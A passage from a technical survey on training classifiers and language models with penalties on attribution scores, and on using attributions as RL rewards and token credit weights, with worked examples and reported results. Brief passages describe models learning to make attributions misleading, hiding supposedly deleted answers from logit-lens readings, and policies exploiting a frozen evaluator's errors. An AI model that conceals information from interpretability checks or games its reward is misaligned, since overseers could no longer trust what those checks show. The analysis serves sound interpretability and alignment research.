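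Lowering the patch's attribution score helps only if the output also comes to depend less on the patch. A new attribution map can't establish this, because training optimized the map directly. Testing it requires intervening on the patch or using shifted test data in which the patch no longer correlates with the label.

### Penalizing the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark irrelevant features with a matrix $A$. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not affect the prediction for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. If $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, the loss is

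$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The middle term is the attribution penalty, which squares the slopes at the marked features. The other two are the usual classification loss and weight decay. Ross and colleagues don't reward large slopes at relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large those slopes should be, and they can rightly be small when an example is far from the decision boundary.

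*Right for the Right Reasons* uses log-probabilities because they worked best in practice, and the formula suggests why. In a two-class model with probability $p$ and logit $z$, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of $z$, which nearly vanishes once the model is confident. The slope of the summed log-probabilities is $(1-2p)$ times the slope of $z$, so at $p = 0.99$ the penalty still acts at almost full strength. The logarithm therefore undoes the saturation of the final softmax, but not of units in earlier layers. The penalty also disappears at $p = 0.5$, where $1-2p$ is zero.

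The weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to tune because validation data usually contain the same misleading feature as the training data, so a model that relies on it will still score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the classification loss have similar magnitudes. In their tests, a weight ten times too large or too small did little harm, but a much larger one reduced the model to guessing.

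To minimize the penalty, the optimizer has to know how each weight $\theta$ affects a slope:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

The software computes the input gradient with a backward pass, keeps a record of that pass, and then runs another backward pass through both the record and the original forward pass, without writing out the full matrix of second derivatives. This procedure roughly doubles the compute of a training step, and *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that it more than doubles the memory.

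#### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. In Decoy MNIST, each picture of a digit has a gray square in one corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training set and is random in the test set. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty applied to the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary MNIST.

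In the experiment on tabular data, they joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors, so that either set could predict the label. A network trained without the penalty was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test set. A network penalized for using those measurements was about equally accurate with and without them. Both experiments changed the unwanted feature at test time, so they are evidence about what the networks relied on.

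A third dataset shows how few annotations the method may need. Two rules separated its small colored images equally well, and networks always learned the rule about the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made the networks learn the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. The main evidence for the switch on this dataset was the gradients themselves.

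Ross and colleagues also have a version for developers who don't know which features are misleading. They train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients, train another model that is penalized for using them, and repeat. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last repetition some models were relying on the gray squares again.

### How saturation satisfies the penalty

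Saturation makes a gradient attribution inaccurate on a frozen model, but during training it also lets the optimizer lower the penalty while the model keeps using the feature.

Take $f(x) = \tanh(wx)$ with the unwanted feature at $x = 1$. The penalty is the squared slope,

$$P(w) = \big(w\,(1-\tanh^2 w)\big)^2,$$

and removing the feature changes the output by $\tanh w$. The penalty is zero at $w = 0$, where the model ignores the feature. It also approaches zero as $w$ grows, where the output depends on the feature as much as it can. Between them, $P$ has a peak where $2w\tanh w = 1$, at $w \approx 0.77$. Below the peak, gradient descent on the penalty lowers $w$. Above it, gradient descent raises $w$.

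The table compares this penalty with a penalty on the squared integrated-gradients score, which is exactly $\tanh^2 w$ for a single feature and a baseline of zero. A positive push means that the penalty raises $w$.

| $w$ | Effect of removing the feature | Squared slope | Push from squared slope | Push from squared integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.155 | −0.33 | −0.73 |
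| 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.200 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.176 | +0.18 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.020 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.00003 | +0.0001 | −0.003 |

A model that starts at $w = 1$ therefore moves in the wrong direction, since the feature's attribution falls toward zero while the effect of removing it rises toward 1. The classification loss pushes the model the same way, because using the misleading feature improves training accuracy.

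The penalty on integrated gradients is zero only at $w = 0$ and always pushes $w$ down. But the push is about 240 times weaker at $w = 4$ than at $w = 1$, because the output is already saturated and changing $w$ hardly affects it. Adding the penalty to a trained model may therefore have little effect on the features the model uses most heavily.

ReLU networks behave a little differently. Suppose two ReLU units together compute $\min(wx, 1)$. At $x = 1$, the squared slope is $w^2$ when $w$ is below 1, so the penalty lowers $w$. Once $w$ exceeds 1, the slope and the penalty's gradient are both zero. The penalty therefore never drives this model into the flat region, but it cannot bring the model back if the classification loss has driven it there. This may help explain why the penalty worked in the small ReLU networks of Ross and colleagues.

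### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, give saturation as a reason to penalize something other than gradients. Integrated gradients avoid the problem but are too slow to recompute at every training step. Their alternative, expected gradients, replaces the fixed baseline with a random training example $x'$ and the integral with a random point on the path:

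$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform on } [0,1].$$

They found that one random draw per example was enough during training in their image experiments, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds one gradient computation per step, about as much extra computation as the penalty of Ross and colleagues requires.

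Using one draw also changes what a squared penalty measures, because the average of a squared estimate is the squared average plus the variance. In the tanh example, with the reference fixed at zero, the average penalty is $w(\tanh w - \tfrac13\tanh^3 w)$ instead of $\tanh^2 w$. At large $w$ this grows by about two thirds for each unit of $w$, so its gradient no longer fades. The noise helps here because some draws land on the steep part of the curve. If the penalty uses absolute values instead of squares, the average is $\tanh w$ and the gradient still fades.

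Even without saturation, a feature with a zero score can affect the output if it interacts with other features. Let $f = x_1 - 2x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. The slope for $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$, which falls from 1 to −1 along the path from the baseline to the input. It averages to zero, so the integrated-gradients score of $x_1$ is zero, but removing $x_1$ raises the output from −1 to 0. A model trained with an attribution penalty could learn interactions of this kind.

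Before training with expected gradients, Erion and colleagues compared them with other attributions on 18 tests that mask features in ranked order. On one test, using data with correlated features, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and random attributions 0.03. Plain gradients did badly partly because they barely change between inputs in a nearly linear model, so they can't show whether a feature's value raises or lowers the output. The tests support using expected gradients on an ordinary model, but they don't cover a model trained to reduce those attributions.

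The training experiments penalized attributions that departed from general patterns, instead of marking features as irrelevant. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the penalty was the difference between the attribution scores of neighboring pixels. The penalized network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on test images with strong noise, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty reduced clean accuracy by only half a percentage point, but it improved robustness only modestly. A penalty on plain gradients also gave a small improvement.

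Models were trained to predict how leukemia patients' cells respond to a drug from the activity of their genes. A penalty that gave related genes similar attribution scores significantly improved predictions on new patients. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not, and neither did using a penalty based on a randomized network of gene relationships. In a study of survival, a penalty that concentrated the scores on a few features improved the predictions of models trained on only 100 patients.

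Only the experiment with noisy images changed the inputs. The medical results come from ordinary held-out data, so they show that the penalties were useful but not what the models relied on. Erion and colleagues used expected gradients, the same attributions they had penalized in training, to measure how few features the survival model used.

### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues penalize $\beta$, the part of the output that contextual decomposition assigns to a group of features. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds

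$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S}\big\rVert_1,$$

where $S$ is a group of features in example $i$ and $e_{i,S}$ is the target score, usually zero. With the averaging rule given earlier, the score in the tanh example is $\tanh w$, so CDEP would not reward saturation there. The forward pass computes $\beta$, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation.

CDEP scores groups of features, so it can penalize combinations as well as single features, or single features alone. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own color during training, and the test set inverts the colors. A single pixel reveals color but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalized the scores of single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0% with CDEP, compared with 10% (chance level) with expected gradients and 0.2% with a gradient penalty. CDEP reduced the reliance on color, but most of it remained.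 On Decoy MNIST, where the misleading feature is a separate square, all three penalties raised accuracy from 60% to between 97% and 99%.

They also trained a small recurrent network on film reviews, after adding words to the training reviews that revealed their sentiment. The test reviews had no such link between the added words and sentiment, so the results show how the network performed on data that differed from its training data.

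| Misleading words in training | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" or "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" or "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" or "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The evidence is weaker for the skin photographs. On images without patches, the AUC rose only from 0.87 to 0.89. Training without any of the patch images gave 0.88, so this measure could hardly have shown a large improvement. The gradient penalty gave 0.75, which was worse than no penalty, but Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and limit their search for good settings because of memory limits.

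Another experiment used CDEP to increase attribution instead of reducing it. A network trained to predict whether defendants would reoffend wrongly flagged 47% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 22% of white defendants who did not. Hiding race from the network barely changed these rates (44% and 23%), because other features differ between the groups. A penalty that completely stopped the network from using race could therefore have left the disparity in place. When CDEP instead encouraged the network to use race and its interactions, the rates fell to 39% and 20%.

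The two teams disagree about how much time and memory expected gradients need. Rieger and colleagues report that the method was too slow and used too much memory for the skin photographs. Erion and colleagues say errors in the other team's implementation caused this. In their own test, which trained every layer of the network, expected gradients were faster than CDEP and used less memory. They attribute CDEP's reported advantage to freezing the early layers and computing their outputs in advance. Because CDEP needs a separate pass for each group of features, it suits penalties on a few groups, while expected gradients suit penalties on every feature.

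### Comparing penalties

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained image classifiers to place their attributions inside boxes drawn around the objects. They compared gradient times input, GradCAM, integrated gradients and the built-in scores of B-cos networks. One of their losses maximizes the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

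$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{\text{pixels in box}} A^+}{\sum_{\text{all pixels}} A^+}.$$

B-cos networks did best for attributions at the input, with 71.7% of the positive attribution inside the box and a classification score (F1) of 79.4. The best ordinary networks reached 55.8% with an F1 of 69.0, and networks built to give exact integrated gradients in one backward pass reached 62.3% with an F1 of 68.9. Using boxes on only 25 images raised the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23 percentage points. Applying the loss in the middle of the network instead of at the input made training 1.7 times faster, with similar results.

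These figures measure how well the attributions satisfied the loss. They also combine the effects of the attribution method and the network, since B-cos scores require a B-cos network. The object's share can be high even when the network still relies on the background. Suppose the object has a score of 0.3 and the background behaves like the tanh unit at $w = 1$, with a score of 0.42. The object's share is then 42%. If training raises the background's $w$ to 4, the share rises to 98% although the output now depends more on the background. The loss also ignores negative attributions, so a model could use a forest to rule out "waterbird" without being penalized.

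One experiment did test reliance on the background. In Waterbirds-100, every land bird in training appears on land and every waterbird on water, while the test set mixes them. Rao and colleagues trained B-cos networks with boxes drawn on 1% of the training images, and accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. This is a clear improvement, but it is not far above the 50% expected by chance, so the background still had a strong influence.

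#### Gradient penalties and perturbations

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, compared attribution penalties with perturbation training, which changes the irrelevant features of an example and requires the model to give the right answer anyway. They drew the changes at random or searched for the most harmful one. The table gives percent accuracy on the group of test images where the model was least accurate.

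| Method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Random perturbations | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case perturbations | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case perturbations and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

All three columns give evidence about how much the models rely on irrelevant regions. The decoy test randomizes the misleading half of the image, the plant test replaces the background with an average color, and the skin test separates images with and without patches. Heo and colleagues also added noise to relevant and irrelevant regions in a fourth dataset of ordinary photographs and compared the effects. Combining worst-case perturbations with a gradient penalty again gave the least dependence on irrelevant regions, with an accuracy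 of 94.6%. The gradient penalty alone lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%.

On the decoy images, the size of a penalized gradient was a poor measure of how much the model relied on the decoy. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023. With another form of perturbation training, which computes bounds on the output over a range of changes, it was 6.7, almost 3,000 times as large. Yet the two models had similar average accuracies, 72.5% and 68.1%. The penalty had also shrunk the gradients on the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's, compared with 5% after perturbation training.

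On skin images without a patch, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The average of the two fell from 67.8% to 65.2%, so the penalized network was no better at telling them apart. It may still have relied less on patches, since a network that has learned to associate patches with harmless lesions will treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer. The combined method raised the average to 70.0%.

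Heo and colleagues got worse results with CDEP than Rieger and colleagues did. They used different networks, and their decoy covers half of the image and changes sides, which makes it much harder to ignore than a gray square in a corner. An independent comparison, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), found that both CDEP and the gradient penalty worked on decoy digits. On pictures of clothing with decoys, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, and CDEP raised it to 76.7%. On skin images without patches, neither did better than ordinary training. The ranking of penalties depends on the task and the implementation, and success on images with small added squares doesn't reliably carry over to real photographs.

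Better attribution maps also don't reliably indicate that a model will generalize better. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) trained classifiers with attribution penalties on medical images whose sources shifted between training and testing. On synthetic images, both the maps and the accuracy improved. On real images, many models that generalized well had poor maps, and many with good maps generalized poorly, though the datasets were small.

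A penalty can also miss features that nobody has marked. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) studied a broader class of training penalties on data where the true weights were known. The penalties failed to reduce reliance on a misleading feature when that feature was correlated with relevant information that the researchers had not identified.

### Penalties on logit-lens readings

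Developers can also penalize readings taken from inside a language model. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) studies models edited to stop giving a particular answer, such as "Spain". In logit lens readings, the answer often still ranked highly at intermediate layers before disappearing from the final output. An attacker with access to the weights can look for the answer among the top words at each layer, or among words whose probability rises and then falls across layers.

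One defense is to add a loss that lowers the answer's probability in the lens at every layer. This needs no second derivatives, because the lens is computed in a forward pass. But the loss constrains only the directions that the unembedding uses. As in the earlier example with "Rome" and "Paris", a layer could store the answer in other coordinates, and a later layer could move it back. The answer's probability in the lens would drop to zero while the model kept the information. Including the last layer in the penalty would stop the model from giving the answer directly, but the answer could still contribute to other computations.

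### Remedies

Researchers have trained models to give misleading gradient or attention attributions with nearly unchanged accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey count such manipulation among the well-documented failures of attribution. An ordinary penalty isn't designed to make attributions misleading, but training can have that effect whenever it is easier to make the scores misleading than to change what the model uses.

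#### Smoother models

A slope describes the model only near one input, so it is a better guide to distant inputs when the model curves less. Suppose an unwanted feature is always −1 or 1 in the training data and the model computes $f(x) = (3x - x^3)/2$. The slope is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is zero, yet changing the feature from −1 to 1 moves the output from −1 to 1. Heo and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network, where the decision boundary was flat with respect to the unwanted feature at every training point and curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

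They also analyzed Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions with adjustable smoothness. Even when the slope was zero at every training point, the output could still change with the irrelevant feature, and this change became small only for very smooth functions.

In the tanh example, weight decay can eliminate the saturated solution. If the loss is the squared slope plus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}w^2$, every positive $w$ falls back to zero when $\beta$ is above about 0.2. With a classification loss that rewards the feature, $\beta$ would have to be larger. The main drawback is that weight decay also penalizes the weights on useful features. On the plant images, the gradient-penalized network's attributions covered only a small part of the leaf, which Heo and colleagues explain as the result of excessive smoothing.

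#### Finite perturbations

The most direct remedy is to penalize the effect of changing the feature instead of an estimate of it. In the worst-case version of Heo and colleagues, the loss for one example is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big),$$

where $m$ marks the irrelevant features and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change. The limit matters. In the cubic example at $x = 1$, a change of 0.1 moves the output by only 0.015, so a small $\kappa$ would miss the dependence much as the gradient does.

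Perturbation training works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues consider $D$ irrelevant features that all equal the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of $K/(K+D)$. For $K = 10$, this is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with ninety, because the model can average the ninety noisy copies to recover the label. Searching for the worst change should avoid this averaging, but the search gets harder with more features. The difficulty with many irrelevant features probably explains why adding a gradient penalty helped so much on the decoy digits, where half of the image was irrelevant.

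*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) combines the two approaches by computing gradients at several altered inputs. For text, it swaps words within a list of misleading words and penalizes either the average gradient or the largest one. A slower version searches for the replacements that make the gradient largest. In the tanh example, if the altered inputs include $x = 0$, the largest slope is $w$. The penalty $w^2$ is zero only at $w = 0$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ grows with $w$, so taking the maximum solves both problems in the table.

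*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses perturbations to make attributions more faithful. The method alternates between finding the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output and training the model to keep that output when the rest is erased. Some of the tests used images built so that the informative region was known, and the attributions matched that region. The method doesn't remove misleading features, so if sand in the background predicts "camel", the sand counts as part of the signal.

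#### Directions found in the data

Some manipulations change a model's gradient in directions in which real inputs never vary. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every example. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_1 + 10(x_2 - x_1)$ then give identical predictions, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (−9, 10). A developer could keep only the component of each gradient along (1, 1), the direction in which the data vary. This component is (0.5, 0.5) for both models, so adding multiples of $x_2 - x_1$ no longer changes the attribution.

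The restriction also discards information that a penalty may need. Suppose $x_1$ is the shape of a digit and $x_2$ is its color, and each shape always appears in the same color. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then get the same restricted attribution, but only $f = x_1$ will still work when the colors change. Restricting the gradient protects against manipulation, but it can't distinguish a misleading feature from a useful one that always accompanies it. It also doesn't prevent saturation, since the model's output can be flat along the data.

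### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence on attribution penalties comes from older classifiers of images, tables and short texts, many of them very small by current standards. The closest recent work with language models is also about classification. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) flags tokens that a sentiment classifier should not rely on and penalizes their average squared attribution. An optional second penalty trains the model to represent a review and an altered version of it similarly. On the hardest transfers from one kind of review to another, the attribution penalty alone gave the best results, though better transfer doesn't prove that the classifier stopped using the flagged tokens.

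Other recent methods for language models avoid putting direct training pressure on attributions. *TAME* (2026) uses attributions to choose which tokens to mask during fine-tuning. It aims to reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Masking the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores cut the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while masking the same number of random tokens did not reduce it. *GRAIL* (2026) weights tokens by a gradient-based score in reinforcement learning and blocks gradients from flowing through these token weights.

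## Attribution scores as rewards and credit weights

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes a response, an evaluator scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A developer can use an attribution as the reward, or turn it into credit weights that determine how much each token's probability changes. Either way, the attribution enters the update as a fixed number, which prevents some, but not all, of the gaming that a penalty in the training loss allows.

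### Direct and indirect pressure

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward. Training raises the average reward. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

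The gradient runs through the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, and the reward only scales it.

This formula assumes that $R$ does not depend on $\theta$. If the developer computes the attribution on the policy's own activations, $R$ does depend on $\theta$, and the full gradient has an extra term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)]$. That term is direct pressure, since it changes the weights so that the same text gets a better score. Policy-gradient algorithms treat the score as a constant, which drops this term and leaves only indirect pressure.

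Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and their attribution scores are 0.2 and 0.8. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the difference between their logits (second minus first) is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15, which shifts probability toward the second answer. Optimizing the scores directly could also raise the first answer's score without changing its text.

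An attribution that reads the policy's own activations can drift even when the extra term is left out, because every update changes the weights that produce those activations. Using a frozen evaluator, whose weights stay fixed throughout training, prevents this. The reward then depends on $\theta$ only through $y$, so the extra term is zero and the policy can change its score only by changing its text. The policy can still learn to write text that exploits the evaluator's errors, which persist throughout training because the evaluator is frozen.

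Most recent work on credit weights builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the answer. Credit weights replace this shared advantage $A$ with $A\,w_t$ for token $t$.

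Errors in the weights do the most harm when they differ between good and bad responses. Suppose the word "clearly" has no effect on the answer and appears equally often in correct responses, which have an advantage of 1, and wrong ones, which have an advantage of −1. With equal weights, the updates cancel. They also cancel if the attribution wrongly gives "clearly" a weight of 3 everywhere, although training becomes noisier. But if the weight is 3 in correct responses and 1 in wrong ones, the average weighted advantage is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the policy learns to write "clearly" more often.

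### Spreading a judge's verdict over tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, work on open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Their evaluator, or judge, is a frozen copy of the policy as it was before training. The procedure has six steps:

1. The judge reads the prompt, the response and one criterion, and outputs "True" or "False".
2. One backward pass gives the gradient $g_t$ of the log-probability of that verdict with respect to $e_t$, the input vector (embedding) of each response token.
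3. Each token's score is gradient times input, $b_t = g_t \cdot e_t$.
4. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns the scores into shares $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1.
5. If the judge considers the criterion met, each token earns its share of the criterion's weight. The algorithm adds these rewards over all criteria and normalizes them.
6. For each token, the algorithm sums the rewards from that token to the end of the response. The advantage is this sum minus the average over all tokens of all responses in the group, divided by the standard deviation.

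Zhang and colleagues justify the scores with a Taylor expansion, where the sum of the $b_t$ approximates the difference between the judge's log-probability on the response and its log-probability on all-zero embeddings. The softmax then changes the ratios between the scores. At a temperature of 1, scores of 4 and 2 give shares in a ratio of about 7.4 to 1, while scores of 0.4 and 0.2 give a ratio of 1.2 to 1.

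This makes the method sensitive to the judge's confidence. If the judge gives "True" a probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ is $1 - p$ times the slope of the logit difference. Suppose the scores of three tokens are 2, 1 and 0 when $p$ is 0.5. If $p$ rises to 0.999 and the logit slopes stay the same, the scores shrink to 0.004, 0.002 and 0, and the softmax gives each token about a third of the reward. At a fixed temperature, the rewards therefore differ least between tokens when the judge is most confident.

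Summing rewards from each token to the end also favors early tokens. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the sums are 1, 0.33 and 0.09. If the group's only other response has three tokens and zero reward, the average sum over all six tokens is 0.24. The last token of the successful response then gets a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

Despite these problems, the method beat ordinary GRPO in all 24 comparisons, which covered three policies, four datasets and two grading models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after GRPO and 44.5 after Grad2Reward. Replacing the frozen copy with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised Grad2Reward's score only to 45.9.

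The choice of attribution method mattered more. Zhang and colleagues tried scoring tokens by the size of the gradient alone, ignoring its direction. The GRPO row in their ablation table repeats the untrained model's scores, which makes these versions look much better than GRPO. According to the scores reported elsewhere in the paper, GRPO averaged 41.7 over the four datasets. The versions based on gradient size averaged 41.3 and 41.9, and gradient times input averaged 44.6. So a token-level reward does not help by itself, and the gain seems to depend on how the method divides the reward among tokens.

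### From step rewards to token rewards

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), defines a token's influence as the fall in the step's reward $R_s$ when a neutral token replaces it. P2T approximates this with the first-order estimate behind attribution patching:

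$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R_s \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing),$$

where $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the neutral token. Each token in the step then receives

$$R_i = R_s\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right),$$

with $\eta = 0.5$, and P2T adds this reward to the response's GRPO advantage. The reward model stays frozen. Because the formula divides by the sum of the influences, a confident reward model that shrinks all the gradients equally does not change the shares, unlike in Grad2Reward.

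The formula ignores the sign of the influence. Suppose a good step has a reward of 1, and its two tokens have influences of 3 and −1. The formula gives them 1.375 and 1.125, so the second token gets a bonus even though it lowered the step's reward. A signed version would give it 0.875.

Wu and colleagues tested these choices by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

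| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.0 |
| Plus the step reward, equal for every token in the step | 50.6 |
| Plus token attribution (P2T) | 53.8 |
| P2T with signed influences | 52.6 |
| P2T with the average embedding as baseline | 52.5 |
| P2T with a zero baseline | 51.4 |
| P2T with the end-of-turn marker as baseline | 50.3 |

Token attribution adds 3.2 points to the step reward's result, but the choice of baseline can cancel the whole gain. The default baseline is the padding token, which almost never occurs inside a response. The end-of-turn marker did worst. Wu and colleagues suggest that it signals a complete response, which is relevant to the reward model's score. Replacing a token with this marker therefore adds evidence as well as removing some. Zero and average embeddings avoid this problem, but the reward model was never trained on such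 vectors.

The bad baseline also serves as a rough control. It changes only which tokens get the bonus, not the formula or the total reward, so the gain appears to depend on the choice of tokens. But the bonus is small. In a 100-token step, the average token's reward rises by 0.5%, and the reward of a token with a tenth of all the influence rises by 5%. Doubling or halving $\eta$ changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. A few tokens probably hold most of the influence if such small adjustments can add 3.2 points. Chance may also account for part of the difference, because the table gives only one figure per setting, with no error range.

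P2T improved on GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. On AIME 2024, a high school competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 28.8% to 40.3%. Reward model quality mattered about as much as the attribution, since accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% across three reward models.

These results don't establish that the token scores are faithful. P2T defines a token's influence as the exact effect of replacing it, but the ablations don't compare the first-order estimate with that effect. Moving from a real token's embedding to the padding token's is a large change, so the estimate may be far off. An unfaithful score could still improve training if it tends to favor useful tokens.

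### How accurate the credit needs to be

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests exact replacement and a gradient estimate in the same training loop. The exact version replaces each token with a padding token and measures how much this changes the policy's distribution over the final answer, in KL divergence. Tokens with high scores then get more credit than average and tokens with low scores get less, while the total stays the same. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks and the relative training time per token.

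| Credit weights | Accuracy (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 1.0 |
| Random | 51.1 | not given |
| Policy's uncertainty at each token | 52.5 | not given |
| Gradient estimate | 53.2 | 1.4 |
| Exact replacement | 53.7 | 4.2 |

The gradient version achieves about four fifths of the improvement in a small fraction of the extra time, although it is a crude estimate. The KL divergence's gradient is zero at the unaltered input, which is the same problem that attribution patching has with this measure. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to all the embeddings and taking the gradient at the noisy point. This gradient is approximately the curvature multiplied by the noise, so a token's score depends on the random draw and on the noise added to other tokens. The score still works nearly as well as exact replacement, which suggests that a rough ranking is enough for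 credit weights.

A separate test supports the rankings. Li and colleagues replaced single tokens in 500 responses with the policy's second choice, let it finish the response, and recorded whether the answer switched between right and wrong. Both attributions found more of these pivotal tokens than the policy's uncertainty did, and exact replacement found the most. How the weights enter the update is just as important. When the method boosted tokens but never reduced any, training became unstable and accuracy on one benchmark fell to 61.3%, against 75.8% for plain GRPO. The policy also scores itself in these experiments, so the method lacks the protection of a frozen evaluator.

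Even an exact replacement effect may be the wrong quantity to use in training. Suppose the policy splits its probability between "big" and "large", and the evaluator scores both equally. Replacing "large" with a padding token damages the sentence, so "large" gets a high attribution score. But an update at that position only moves probability between two equally good words.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, avoid this by using the policy's own alternatives as the baseline. If $W_b$ is the embedding of candidate token $b$ and $p_t(b)$ its probability, their estimate of the candidate's advantage is

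$$C_t(b) = \nabla_{e_t} R \cdot \Big(W_b - \sum_c p_t(c)\,W_c\Big).$$

For "big" and "large", this value is close to zero. The method, DATC, combines these values to estimate how much the reward would rise if the sampled token became more likely. It then gives more weight to positions where the planned update should help most. The reward model is frozen, but it must share the policy's vocabulary.

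Hu and colleagues also ran P2T in their own setting, where a reward model scores whole responses to general instructions. The table shows the percentage of responses from Qwen3-14B-Base that beat reference responses on two benchmarks.

| Credit weights | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, weights shuffled among positions | 32.6 | 27.0 |

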